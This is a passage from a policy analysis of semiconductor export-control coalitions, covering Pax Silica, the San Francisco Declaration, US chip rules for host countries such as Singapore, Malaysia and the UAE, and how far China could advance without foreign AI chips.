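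Just Security's "CoCom 2.0" is a more definite proposal that would bring together the six main producers, starting with chipmaking equipment and later extending to the rest of the supply chain. Its legal basis would be the Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act, or STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in late April 2026 along with 21 other export control bills. Committee approval is an early stage, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress opens in January 2027.

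The STRIDE Act would require the secretary of state to identify a "shared set of objectives" with allies and to work on aligning controls on equipment, materials, design software and skilled people. It would extend the effort to photoresists, specialty gases and advanced substrates, the chemicals and base materials that a fab uses up. American law has a gap in its controls on these materials, according to Just Security. Congress cannot, however, require the Dutch government to share the objectives that the State Department is told to look for.

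| Arrangement | Members | Aim | Missing from the six main producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, with Russia and without China | Controls on arms and dual-use goods, with no target state | Taiwan |
| "Wassenaar minus one" | The other 41 | The same, without Russian vetoes | Taiwan |
| US licence exception, September 2024 | Nine European countries, Japan and Australia, with the United States deciding | Equivalent controls on up to 24 technologies | At least South Korea and Taiwan |
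| Wolf and Weinstein's fifth regime | No fixed list, with the United States and South Korea possibly leading | Non-proliferation, China's military use of civilian technology, human rights | Undecided |
| "CoCom 2.0" | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Keeping chipmaking equipment, and later other chip technology, from China | None |

### Do the like-minded countries share an aim?

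Governments may all dislike the idea of the Chinese army using advanced AI, but fewer will say publicly that a control is aimed at China, and fewer still will give up sales for it. CSIS reports that European allies worry about controls that explicitly target China, because European experts expect Beijing to take them as a direct provocation. Europeans also want some assurance that the controls won't favour American firms. The Dutch government calls its own controls country-neutral, although in practice they mostly affect China. A regime that required its members to name China might lose the Netherlands, even if the Dutch were willing to keep refusing export licences.

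The number of aims a regime has matters as much as how strongly governments hold them, because each added aim reduces the number of governments that accept them all. Just Security argues for slowing China's progress in ordinary chips, the kind found in cars and refrigerators, as well as in advanced ones. It expects China to pass Taiwan as the leading producer of ordinary chips by 2027. A German minister might gladly help keep AI chips from the Chinese military but see no reason to stop a Chinese factory from making parts for washing machines. Adding human rights as an aim might appeal to European parliaments, but it would conflict with inviting Gulf monarchies that have money and electricity for data centres.

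Members of a supplier group need a shared aim for the goods they control, which is narrower than the general similarity in values that the word "like-minded" suggests. The Soviet Union and the United States had enough of a common aim to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group together, despite their different values. Shared values may make agreement on chips more likely, but they can't replace it.

Just Security itself expects that some allies would need pushing. It supports passing the STRIDE Act together with the MATCH Act, which threatens allies that do not align. Governments with the same aim should not need threats unless they want the control and are only free-riding, which a penalty can deal with. But the Dutch cabinet's stated objections concern its sovereignty and its relations with China, and a penalty would not resolve those concerns.

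### Supply and speed

Wolf and Weinstein write that a relatively small group of allies and partners produces almost all the core technologies of concern. CSIS observes that many suppliers of dual-use goods are outside the existing regimes. It puts the number of countries willing to enforce strict controls at fewer than 40, and describes nearly 150 others as a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Both can be right, because they are describing different sets of goods. A few allies make all the EUV machines and most of the high-bandwidth memory, but they don't dominate the supply of every machine tool, sensor and chemical with a possible military use. A small regime therefore needs a short control list. If the STRIDE Act led a group of six countries to control industrial gases as well as lithography machines, the members would have to check whether they still held enough of the supply.

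The way advocates choose members is also somewhat circular. The six countries in CoCom 2.0 are the ones that make the hardware, and advocates label them "like-minded" afterwards. No one would leave out the Netherlands for lack of enthusiasm, because without ASML there would be little to control. A producer that doubts the regime's aims fails the test of shared aims, but the regime cannot exclude it if its supply is indispensable. The regime then has to persuade the producer, pay it, or narrow its own aim to something the producer accepts.

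A small European membership also has the problem that Dombrovskis described. The Netherlands and Germany would belong to CoCom 2.0, but the other 25 EU states would not. ASML could hardly send a lithography machine to China through another EU country unnoticed, but lenses, lasers and pumps are easier to move. The two governments would need the rest of the EU to adopt their control list, or at least to stop onward exports of the items on it.

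The evidence that small groups decide faster is mixed. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding of January 2023 less than four months after the American controls came out, far more quickly than Wassenaar adds an item. But the Dutch did not cover the older immersion machines until September 2024. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had only seven founding members, and one of them blocked its strictest rule for years. Ten governments passed controls in eight months of 2024 without any group. A small group can meet more often and share intelligence with less risk of leaks, but its size helps little if one member disagrees. The argument that small groups decide faster therefore depends heavily on their members sharing the same aims.

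### Pax Silica, the coalition that exists

While analysts were designing regimes, the US State Department launched a coalition called Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) and Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) list the same seven. Some accounts give a higher number, apparently because they include countries that attended or joined later. The Netherlands took part without signing, and NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD as guests.

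The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* concludes that the State Department chose members mainly for what they could contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Israel and Britain design certain kinds of chip. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in the following months, have energy and large sums to invest. Sweden brought its telecoms equipment industry. At that stage the Netherlands was still refusing to sign despite repeated American requests, and Taiwan was a partner but not a signatory.

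India's accession shows how far the coalition is from a supplier group. India was not part of the December launch. It was invited in January and signed on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026) describes the initiative as a way to spread American technology and so limit the reach of Chinese alternatives. A year earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had put India in a middle tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Pax Silica signatories instead promised to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and attached no licensing requirement. India thus joined to get hardware. Bhandari expects it to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and to exclude Chinese suppliers only when it judges this to be in its own interest, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

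The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions resilient supply chains, business opportunities and the EU's own "tech sovereignty" as reasons. The Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined at about the same time, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to follow that week. None of those five is a leading producer of chips or chipmaking machines, though Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals and Panama has the Panama Canal. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, ITIF reports.

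### What the signatories have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories "encourage" efforts to work together, "support" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". They intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate" against non-market practices. The word "semiconductors" appears once, in a long list that also includes logistics and energy, and the text does not name China. It contains no list of goods, no promise to refuse a licence, no rule against backfilling, no voting procedure and no criteria for admission.

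The declaration comes close to export controls in one sentence, where the signatories favour working together to enforce their "respective policies" against undue access to sensitive technologies. "Respective" means that each government promises to cooperate in enforcing the rules it already has, without adopting anyone else's. A country with no controls on AI chips could therefore sign without passing any. According to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, the Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding.

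Taiwan accepted far stricter duties in its trade agreement of February 2026 than the Pax Silica text requires. The Dutch government could sign that text in June and still oppose the MATCH Act without contradicting itself.

By August, 35 countries had also signed a companion text to Pax Silica, which ITIF calls the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, has said of the coalition's approach, "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", as New India Abroad reports. A European government can worry about Chinese control of minerals and still want strict laws on AI. By linking the two subjects, the United States has made it harder to win EU support for supply-chain security.

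### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered a smaller group in San Francisco to sign a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

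The baseline consists of two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials, knowledge and production methods that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if it stole or acquired them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport and communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that manage them. An EUV machine would clearly count as a sensitive technology. Many ordinary industrial goods might also count, depending on what "undue economic leverage" means, and the signatories have not agreed on a list that would settle the question.

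The signatories propose five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade and production, and the security and resilience of AI technology. Any common export rules would most naturally come from the security group. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies, which again leaves each government with its own rules. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, notes that the declaration creates neither a common control list nor binding limits on exports to China.

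The Europeans were absent from the ceremony. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to the proposed upgrade inside the EU. Some member states found the definitions too broad and asked for objective criteria, fearing that Washington would otherwise decide what counted as sensitive and then press its partners to restrict it. They remembered the AI Diffusion Rule, which had threatened to divide the single market by placing EU countries in different tiers. The US government also wanted to use the term "Super Intelligence", while the Commission wanted a note explaining that this meant artificial intelligence, the term EU law uses. The final text includes such a footnote.

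On 11 November, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, but they did not finish their internal coordination in time for it to sign four days later. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week, according to a Financial Times report cited by ifeng.com (凤凰网), but it is unconfirmed whether they did. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still referred to the United States and nine participants, though it may have been describing the original ceremony.

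| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed December 2025 | Signed November 2026 |
| Japan | Signed December 2025 | Signed November 2026 |
| South Korea | Signed December 2025 | Signed November 2026 |
| Netherlands | Signed June 2026 | Expected, unconfirmed |
| Germany | Signed June 2026 | Expected, unconfirmed |
| European Commission, for the EU | Signed June 2026 | Expected, unconfirmed |
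| Taiwan | Partner, not a signatory | Not among the ten |

If the ten confirmed signatories became a supplier group, South Korea and the United States could keep high-bandwidth memory from China until Chinese firms could make enough of their own. But the group could not withhold lithography machines without the Netherlands, or stop a Chinese designer from using Taiwan's fabs. American law already applies to some of those sales, independently of the declaration.

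Signing a declaration is also poor evidence of a government's aims. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports at real cost, yet it may not have signed the San Francisco text. Qatar has signed it but has no chipmaking equipment industry whose sales it could restrict. Qualifying for the September 2024 licence exception is better evidence that a government shares the aim of withholding hardware, because it required the government to change its own law. That evidence is still imperfect, since a government may adopt controls under threats from Washington to its firms and drop them once the threat has passed.

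### Supporters, critics and China

Supporters see the vagueness as a reasonable way to start. The Atlantic Council praises Pax Silica for covering minerals, energy, chips and data centres together, and for its stated purpose of building an economic order, not just denying things to China. Earlier American policy had annoyed countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates by treating them as partners in one field and second-class customers in another. At India's signing, Helberg spoke of saying no to "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). On this view, the members do share the aim of relying less on suppliers that could cut them off.

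That aim is genuine, but it differs from the one a supplier group needs. A country can want to buy fewer Chinese minerals while selling China as many machines as before. The two aims could still support each other. Fear of Chinese retaliation is one of the main reasons producers hesitate to restrict exports, and a coalition that built mines and refineries outside China would reduce that fear. Building them would take time, as Japan's long effort to buy fewer rare earths from China showed. The Atlantic Council also points out that the members still depend on mineral-producing countries outside the coalition, and recommends a fund to build refineries in those countries.

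The money for such projects is uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The same report examines the "Silicon Highway", a plan to verify cargo with cryptographic records and AI-based risk assessments, beginning in Panama. Of Pax Silica's projects, this is the closest to an enforcement tool, because it could help customs officers notice smuggled chips. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient.

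Other critics object more to American control than to American disorganisation. Tao reports that French critics have called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe" and argue that it conflicts with the EU's effort to depend less on foreign suppliers, including American ones. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The Atlantic Council argues that officials in Washington disagree about whether China is a customer, a competitor or an adversary. It is hard for allies to share an aim that the United States, as the leading member, has not settled.

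China treats the coalition as a bloc directed against it. On 16 November a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and predicts that excluding China will raise their costs and lose them customers. Tao quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai, who warns Europeans that they may face American extraterritorial rules and pressure to buy American products.

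Ding's warning resembles what some EU governments say themselves, and the history of the foreign direct product rule supports it. The charge of a blockade fits the export laws of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan much better than it fits either declaration, neither of which restricts any sales. Omitting China's name has therefore not protected the signatories from Chinese criticism. The omission may have made it easier for governments such as India and Singapore to sign, but they would have to reconsider if a working group proposed a control list that obviously targeted China.

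## Countries that buy, host or pass on chips

Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, although none of them makes advanced AI chips. They matter to a control regime because chips go to them or through them, so a group made up only of producers can fail even if no member sells chips to China. A company in a third country that has lawfully bought chips can resell them to a Chinese buyer, or keep them in a data centre and let Chinese developers use them over the internet.

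### Resale and remote use

Resale leaves physical evidence. A customs officer may find the chips at a border, and an inspector who visits the original buyer will find them missing. Chips used remotely stay in the data centre, so an inspector could count every one and still not know who was using them, unless the data centre opened its customer records.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In a joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported charges against 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, so the two figures are of the same order. However, they cover different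 years, and the charges cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found.

The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips were suspected of going to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 its agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. On 23 November 2026 the US government moved to add Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

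Remote use was largely legal until that month. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that its export rules did not cover the supply of computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to that subsidiary.

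Many companies seem to have done this. Industry sources quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity runs online shops and social media, so the share used to develop AI must be smaller.

A mutual-restraint regime would have the same problem. A cap on the chips in Chinese data centres would achieve little if Chinese developers could rent as many as they liked in Malaysia, and American developers could escape a cap on American data centres in the same way.

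### Member, partner or object

A country that buys or hosts chips could have one of three roles. A voting member helps write the control list and, under a consensus rule, can block changes to it. A partner has no vote but accepts duties, such as allowing inspections, in return for chips. A country that is merely subject to the controls has agreed to nothing, and other governments decide what its companies may buy.

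Partnership has a Cold War precedent. In the 1980s neutral countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland adopted controls similar to CoCom's, and the United States gave them easier licensing, but they never joined the committee.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed every country in one of three tiers. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

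| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No national limit |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | National limit for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
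| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million over three years, or roughly 50,000 H200s, which score about 15,800 each. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year by a single buyer did not count towards the limit. A company that met strict security conditions could apply to buy up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

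The United States alone set the thresholds and tiers under this arrangement. Japan and the Netherlands could buy as many chips as they liked, but Washington could have moved them to a lower tier at any time. A middle-tier country was at first subject to the controls and could become a partner by signing an agreement.

Governments in the middle tier objected to both the limits and the ranking. The rule put ten EU countries in the top tier and 17 in the middle. Two members of the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Polish ministers asked why a NATO ally should face a limit at all. India's technology industry feared that the rule would hold back plans for large data centres. Few of these countries were close to the 50,000-chip limit at the time, so it would have hurt most of them only later. But investors plan data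 centres years ahead, and a national limit gave them a reason to build elsewhere.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day and went on to the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were in the rule's middle tier and wanted far more chips than it allowed.

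The withdrawal ended a ranking that had offended allies. It also removed the only published terms on which a country outside the top tier could qualify for more chips, so each government then had to negotiate its own.

### The November 2026 rule

The next attempt came eighteen months later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the US government receives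 certain reports. A Singaporean bank therefore needs a licence for the same chips that Google can install in a Singapore data centre without one.

The conditions on remote access apply to data centres everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Sites that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips needs a licence at that point, and one that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027. Officials decide each application on its merits. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social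 media companies use to recommend products and posts.

The Commerce Department has also promised to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their standing in the American export system. A host government can therefore be penalised for failing to enforce an American rule, even if it never agreed to enforce it.

The exemption for American companies could offer an alternative to making host countries members. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft owned most of the chips in Malaysia, the US government could impose its conditions on those companies directly and would need less from the Malaysian government. But this would give American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and it would do little to prevent resale, because smugglers get their chips through other buyers.

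### Singapore

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and the BIS press release on the new rule is dated the same day. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list any of the other four countries that now need licences as signatories.

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026), and a spokesperson defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, was already discussing the licence rules with US officials (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026). On 17 November, she and Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary responsible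 for export controls, agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

The US government has reason to worry about Singapore. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but that only 1% of the chips are used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the chips never enter the country, because companies in Singapore buy them and have them shipped directly to other countries. This is normal for a trading centre and does not show that the chips went to China, but it means that companies in Singapore hold the paperwork for a great many chips that the country's customs officers never see.

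Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts firmly against businesses that use the country to get round them. In practice it relies on its own laws against fraud and false declarations. In early 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. This approach works when somebody has lied, but a Singaporean trader who openly sold American chips to a Chinese company in violation of American law might not break any Singaporean law.

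Singapore's own investigation of Megaspeed shows how limited this approach can be. The police and customs looked into possible false declarations over the purchase of servers. They gave one executive a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police, and barred her from returning to Singapore. On 12 November 2026 the authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans, although the two sides had inspected the company together. A regime that required members to share evidence might have helped, though it might also have revealed that there was too little evidence to share.

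Singapore acts as a partner by admitting American inspectors and negotiating over terms, but the November rule still treats it as a target of the controls. The United States can fairly answer that the declaration never promised licence-free chips and that the rule concerns companies in Singapore, not the government's sincerity. But that leaves other governments wondering what they would gain by signing.

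### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has needed American licences for advanced chips since October 2023. The November 2026 rule changes little for the UAE because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it restored the earlier licence requirements for whole groups of countries, including the one the UAE belongs to. The UAE's formal position is no better than Singapore's, but unlike Singapore it has an agreement about the licences.

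The United States and the UAE announced the agreement in May 2025, during Trump's visit. It provides for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts. A draft reportedly allowed imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country buy a tenth of that number over three years without special approval. About a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company close to the ruling family, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. In return, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with the American ones, to guard against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Deliveries to G42 started on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips,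 on security and reporting conditions.

The UAE obtained these terms even though American officials had suspected G42 of being too close to China. The company gave up Chinese equipment and investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. It could do so quickly because the Emirati state has great influence over a few large companies. Singapore has thousands of private trading firms and cannot make a comparable promise on their behalf. The UAE also had energy and capital to offer, which probably counted for more than its enforcement record.

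Such a deal makes the UAE a partner bound by conditions. It gets far more chips than most members of a supplier group would, but it has no influence over the rules. A future administration could also stop issuing the licences. Bilateral deals encourage each host country to hold out for better terms than its neighbour's. Common conditions would let governments know in advance what they had to do.

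### What host countries could contribute

The strongest reason to bring these countries in is that they have information and legal powers that producers lack. Customs records are one example. If a country records every advanced chip that arrives or leaves, then

chips present = arrivals − departures − chips scrapped

Suppose exporters report sending 10,000 chips to a country, and customs records show that 2,000 left again under permits. If no one has scrapped any, inspectors should find 8,000. If they find 7,000, they know that 1,000 are missing and which owners to question.

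According to Teoh, Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 American AI chips have needed a permit to leave the country. In mid-November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any had been re-exported. For Singapore, company records would be more useful than customs data, since most of the chips sold there go to other countries.

Inspectors also need the host country's consent. American agents have no power to search a building in Singapore or Malaysia, and the visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 depended on local officers. To check remote use, inspectors would have to see customer records as well as chips. Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose their users, though Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of their services. The Malaysian government was considering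 a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

None of this strictly requires a vote, because a partner can also share records and admit inspectors. Recent events in Malaysia suggest that pressure can be enough. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation. Eight days later he told data centre operators to comply with the American restrictions, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. After the United States blacklisted the subsidiary, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve any of the seven listed entities.

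Malaysia had good reason to give way. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The country's 117 data centres could need up to 23.5 gigawatts of power. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) describes them as approved projects, and most can't have been completed, since capacity today is only 1.4 gigawatts. The unfinished centres still need chips, so Washington can threaten to withhold them. That leverage will shrink once the centres have their chips, or if Chinese companies can supply them instead. A vote, or at least a formal right to be consulted, would give Malaysia a reason to keep cooperating after that.

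### Weak enforcement, divided loyalties and slow decisions

Opponents of membership point first to weak enforcement. A supplier group normally lets its members trade more freely with one another, so admitting a country that cannot stop smuggling would make smuggling easier. This is a good argument against licence-free trade with such a country, but a regime can grant voting rights without trade privileges. Malaysia could take part in decisions while its companies still needed licences, and earn exemptions as its inspections improved. Enforcement can also be weak outside host countries. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed seventeen months after inspecting it, and Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

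Divided loyalties, such as Malaysia's, are harder to deal with. China invested around RM38 billion in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, against about RM60 billion from the United States. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies make there go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own market. A supplier group directed at China could hardly share its plans with such a government, because someone in it might warn a company that it was about to be blacklisted.

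The Netherlands and South Korea also have large interests in China, as defenders of wider membership could point out, but both are indispensable producers, so a group has to put up with their doubts. No single host country is indispensable, since an exporter can send the chips to a data centre elsewhere. Malaysia's position therefore rules out a vote in a supplier group for now, but not a partnership with inspections and permits. In a mutual-restraint regime that included China, Malaysia's good relations with both powers would be an advantage, because each side might accept Malaysian data centres as neutral ground.

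More members would also slow decisions down. If each of the six main producers had a 95% chance of accepting a given change to the control list, independently of the others, the change would pass about 74% of the time under a consensus rule (0.95⁶). If three host countries joined, each with a 70% chance of accepting it, the change would pass only 25% of the time (0.95⁶ × 0.7³). These numbers are invented, and real governments influence one another, but a few hesitant members can reduce the chance of agreement more than a larger number of willing ones.

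One remedy is to let host countries vote only on the measures they have to carry out. They would help decide how inspections work, what records data centres keep and how quickly members share evidence, while the producers alone would decide which chips and machines to control. Singapore might accept this, because it has already offered inspections and mainly wants predictable access. It would still have no say over a threshold that could cut off its own companies, so it might reasonably ask for advance notice of changes and a way to appeal. The United States gave it neither before the November rule, which took effect on the day it was published and was opened to public comment only afterwards.

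## China as target, member or co-founder

American officials have inspected a company in Singapore and pressed Malaysia over re-exports mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. In a regime built on that policy, China is the target, and the members decide what to deny it. A mutual-restraint regime would need China inside, either as a co-founder that can keep unwelcome rules out of the founding text or as a later member that has to accept the text as it stands. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while it was CoCom's target, so one state can hold two of these roles if the regimes cover different goods.

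### Can limits that leave China out contain the danger?

The argument for including China has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger comes from any leading AI developer, whatever its nationality.
2. China can remain a leading developer without foreign chips.
3. So limits that omit China do not contain the danger.

The first premise fits accidents, such as losing control of an AI system, better than deliberate military use. Even for accidents, the word "leading" may be too narrow, because a developer that reaches a dangerous level two years after the leaders is just as dangerous by then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt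 elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The first premise therefore supports including China, but not limiting the regime to the United States and China.

The conclusion also depends on how long the limits have to work. If export controls delayed China until researchers had learned to make powerful AI safe, a regime without China would have succeeded. Scher and Thiergart write that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead, because Washington could then govern the most advanced development through domestic law, at least in the short term. This would require the United States to limit its own companies.

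### How far China could get without foreign chips

Rhodium Group's two scenarios of 2 December 2026 allow a rough test of the second premise. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies. In the other, it cuts off remote access and H200 sales. Rhodium treats ending smuggling and unregulated remote access as a prerequisite for both.

| American advantage in computing power | Transactional approach | Strict enforcement |
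|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 times | 5 times |

Dividing 1 by each ratio gives China's computing power as a share of the American total. If that total is the same in every scenario, China's share in 2030 under strict enforcement would be about 6% with weak domestic production (1/17) and 20% with strong production (1/5). With rented access to American computing power, the shares would be 20% and 33%. Strong production and rented access would therefore each add some 13 or 14 percentage points, and strict controls would leave China far behind only if its own chip production were also weak.

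It is not obvious whether 6% or 20% is enough to remain a leading developer. One way to judge is to convert the gap into time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computing power used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. If both countries devote the same share of their chips to their largest training run, then

delay in months ≈ 6 × log₂(gap)

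A fivefold gap amounts to a delay of about 14 months, and a seventeenfold gap to about two years. On this estimate, China would still reach any given level of computing power, but later.

Recent Chinese models have been closer to the American ones than the formula predicts. Rhodium puts the gap before strict enforcement at about six times, which by that formula would mean a delay of 15 or 16 months. But Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, though well behind in chips and cloud computing. Three months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Chinese developers can save computing power by learning from published research and by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better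 one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them, along with export controls.

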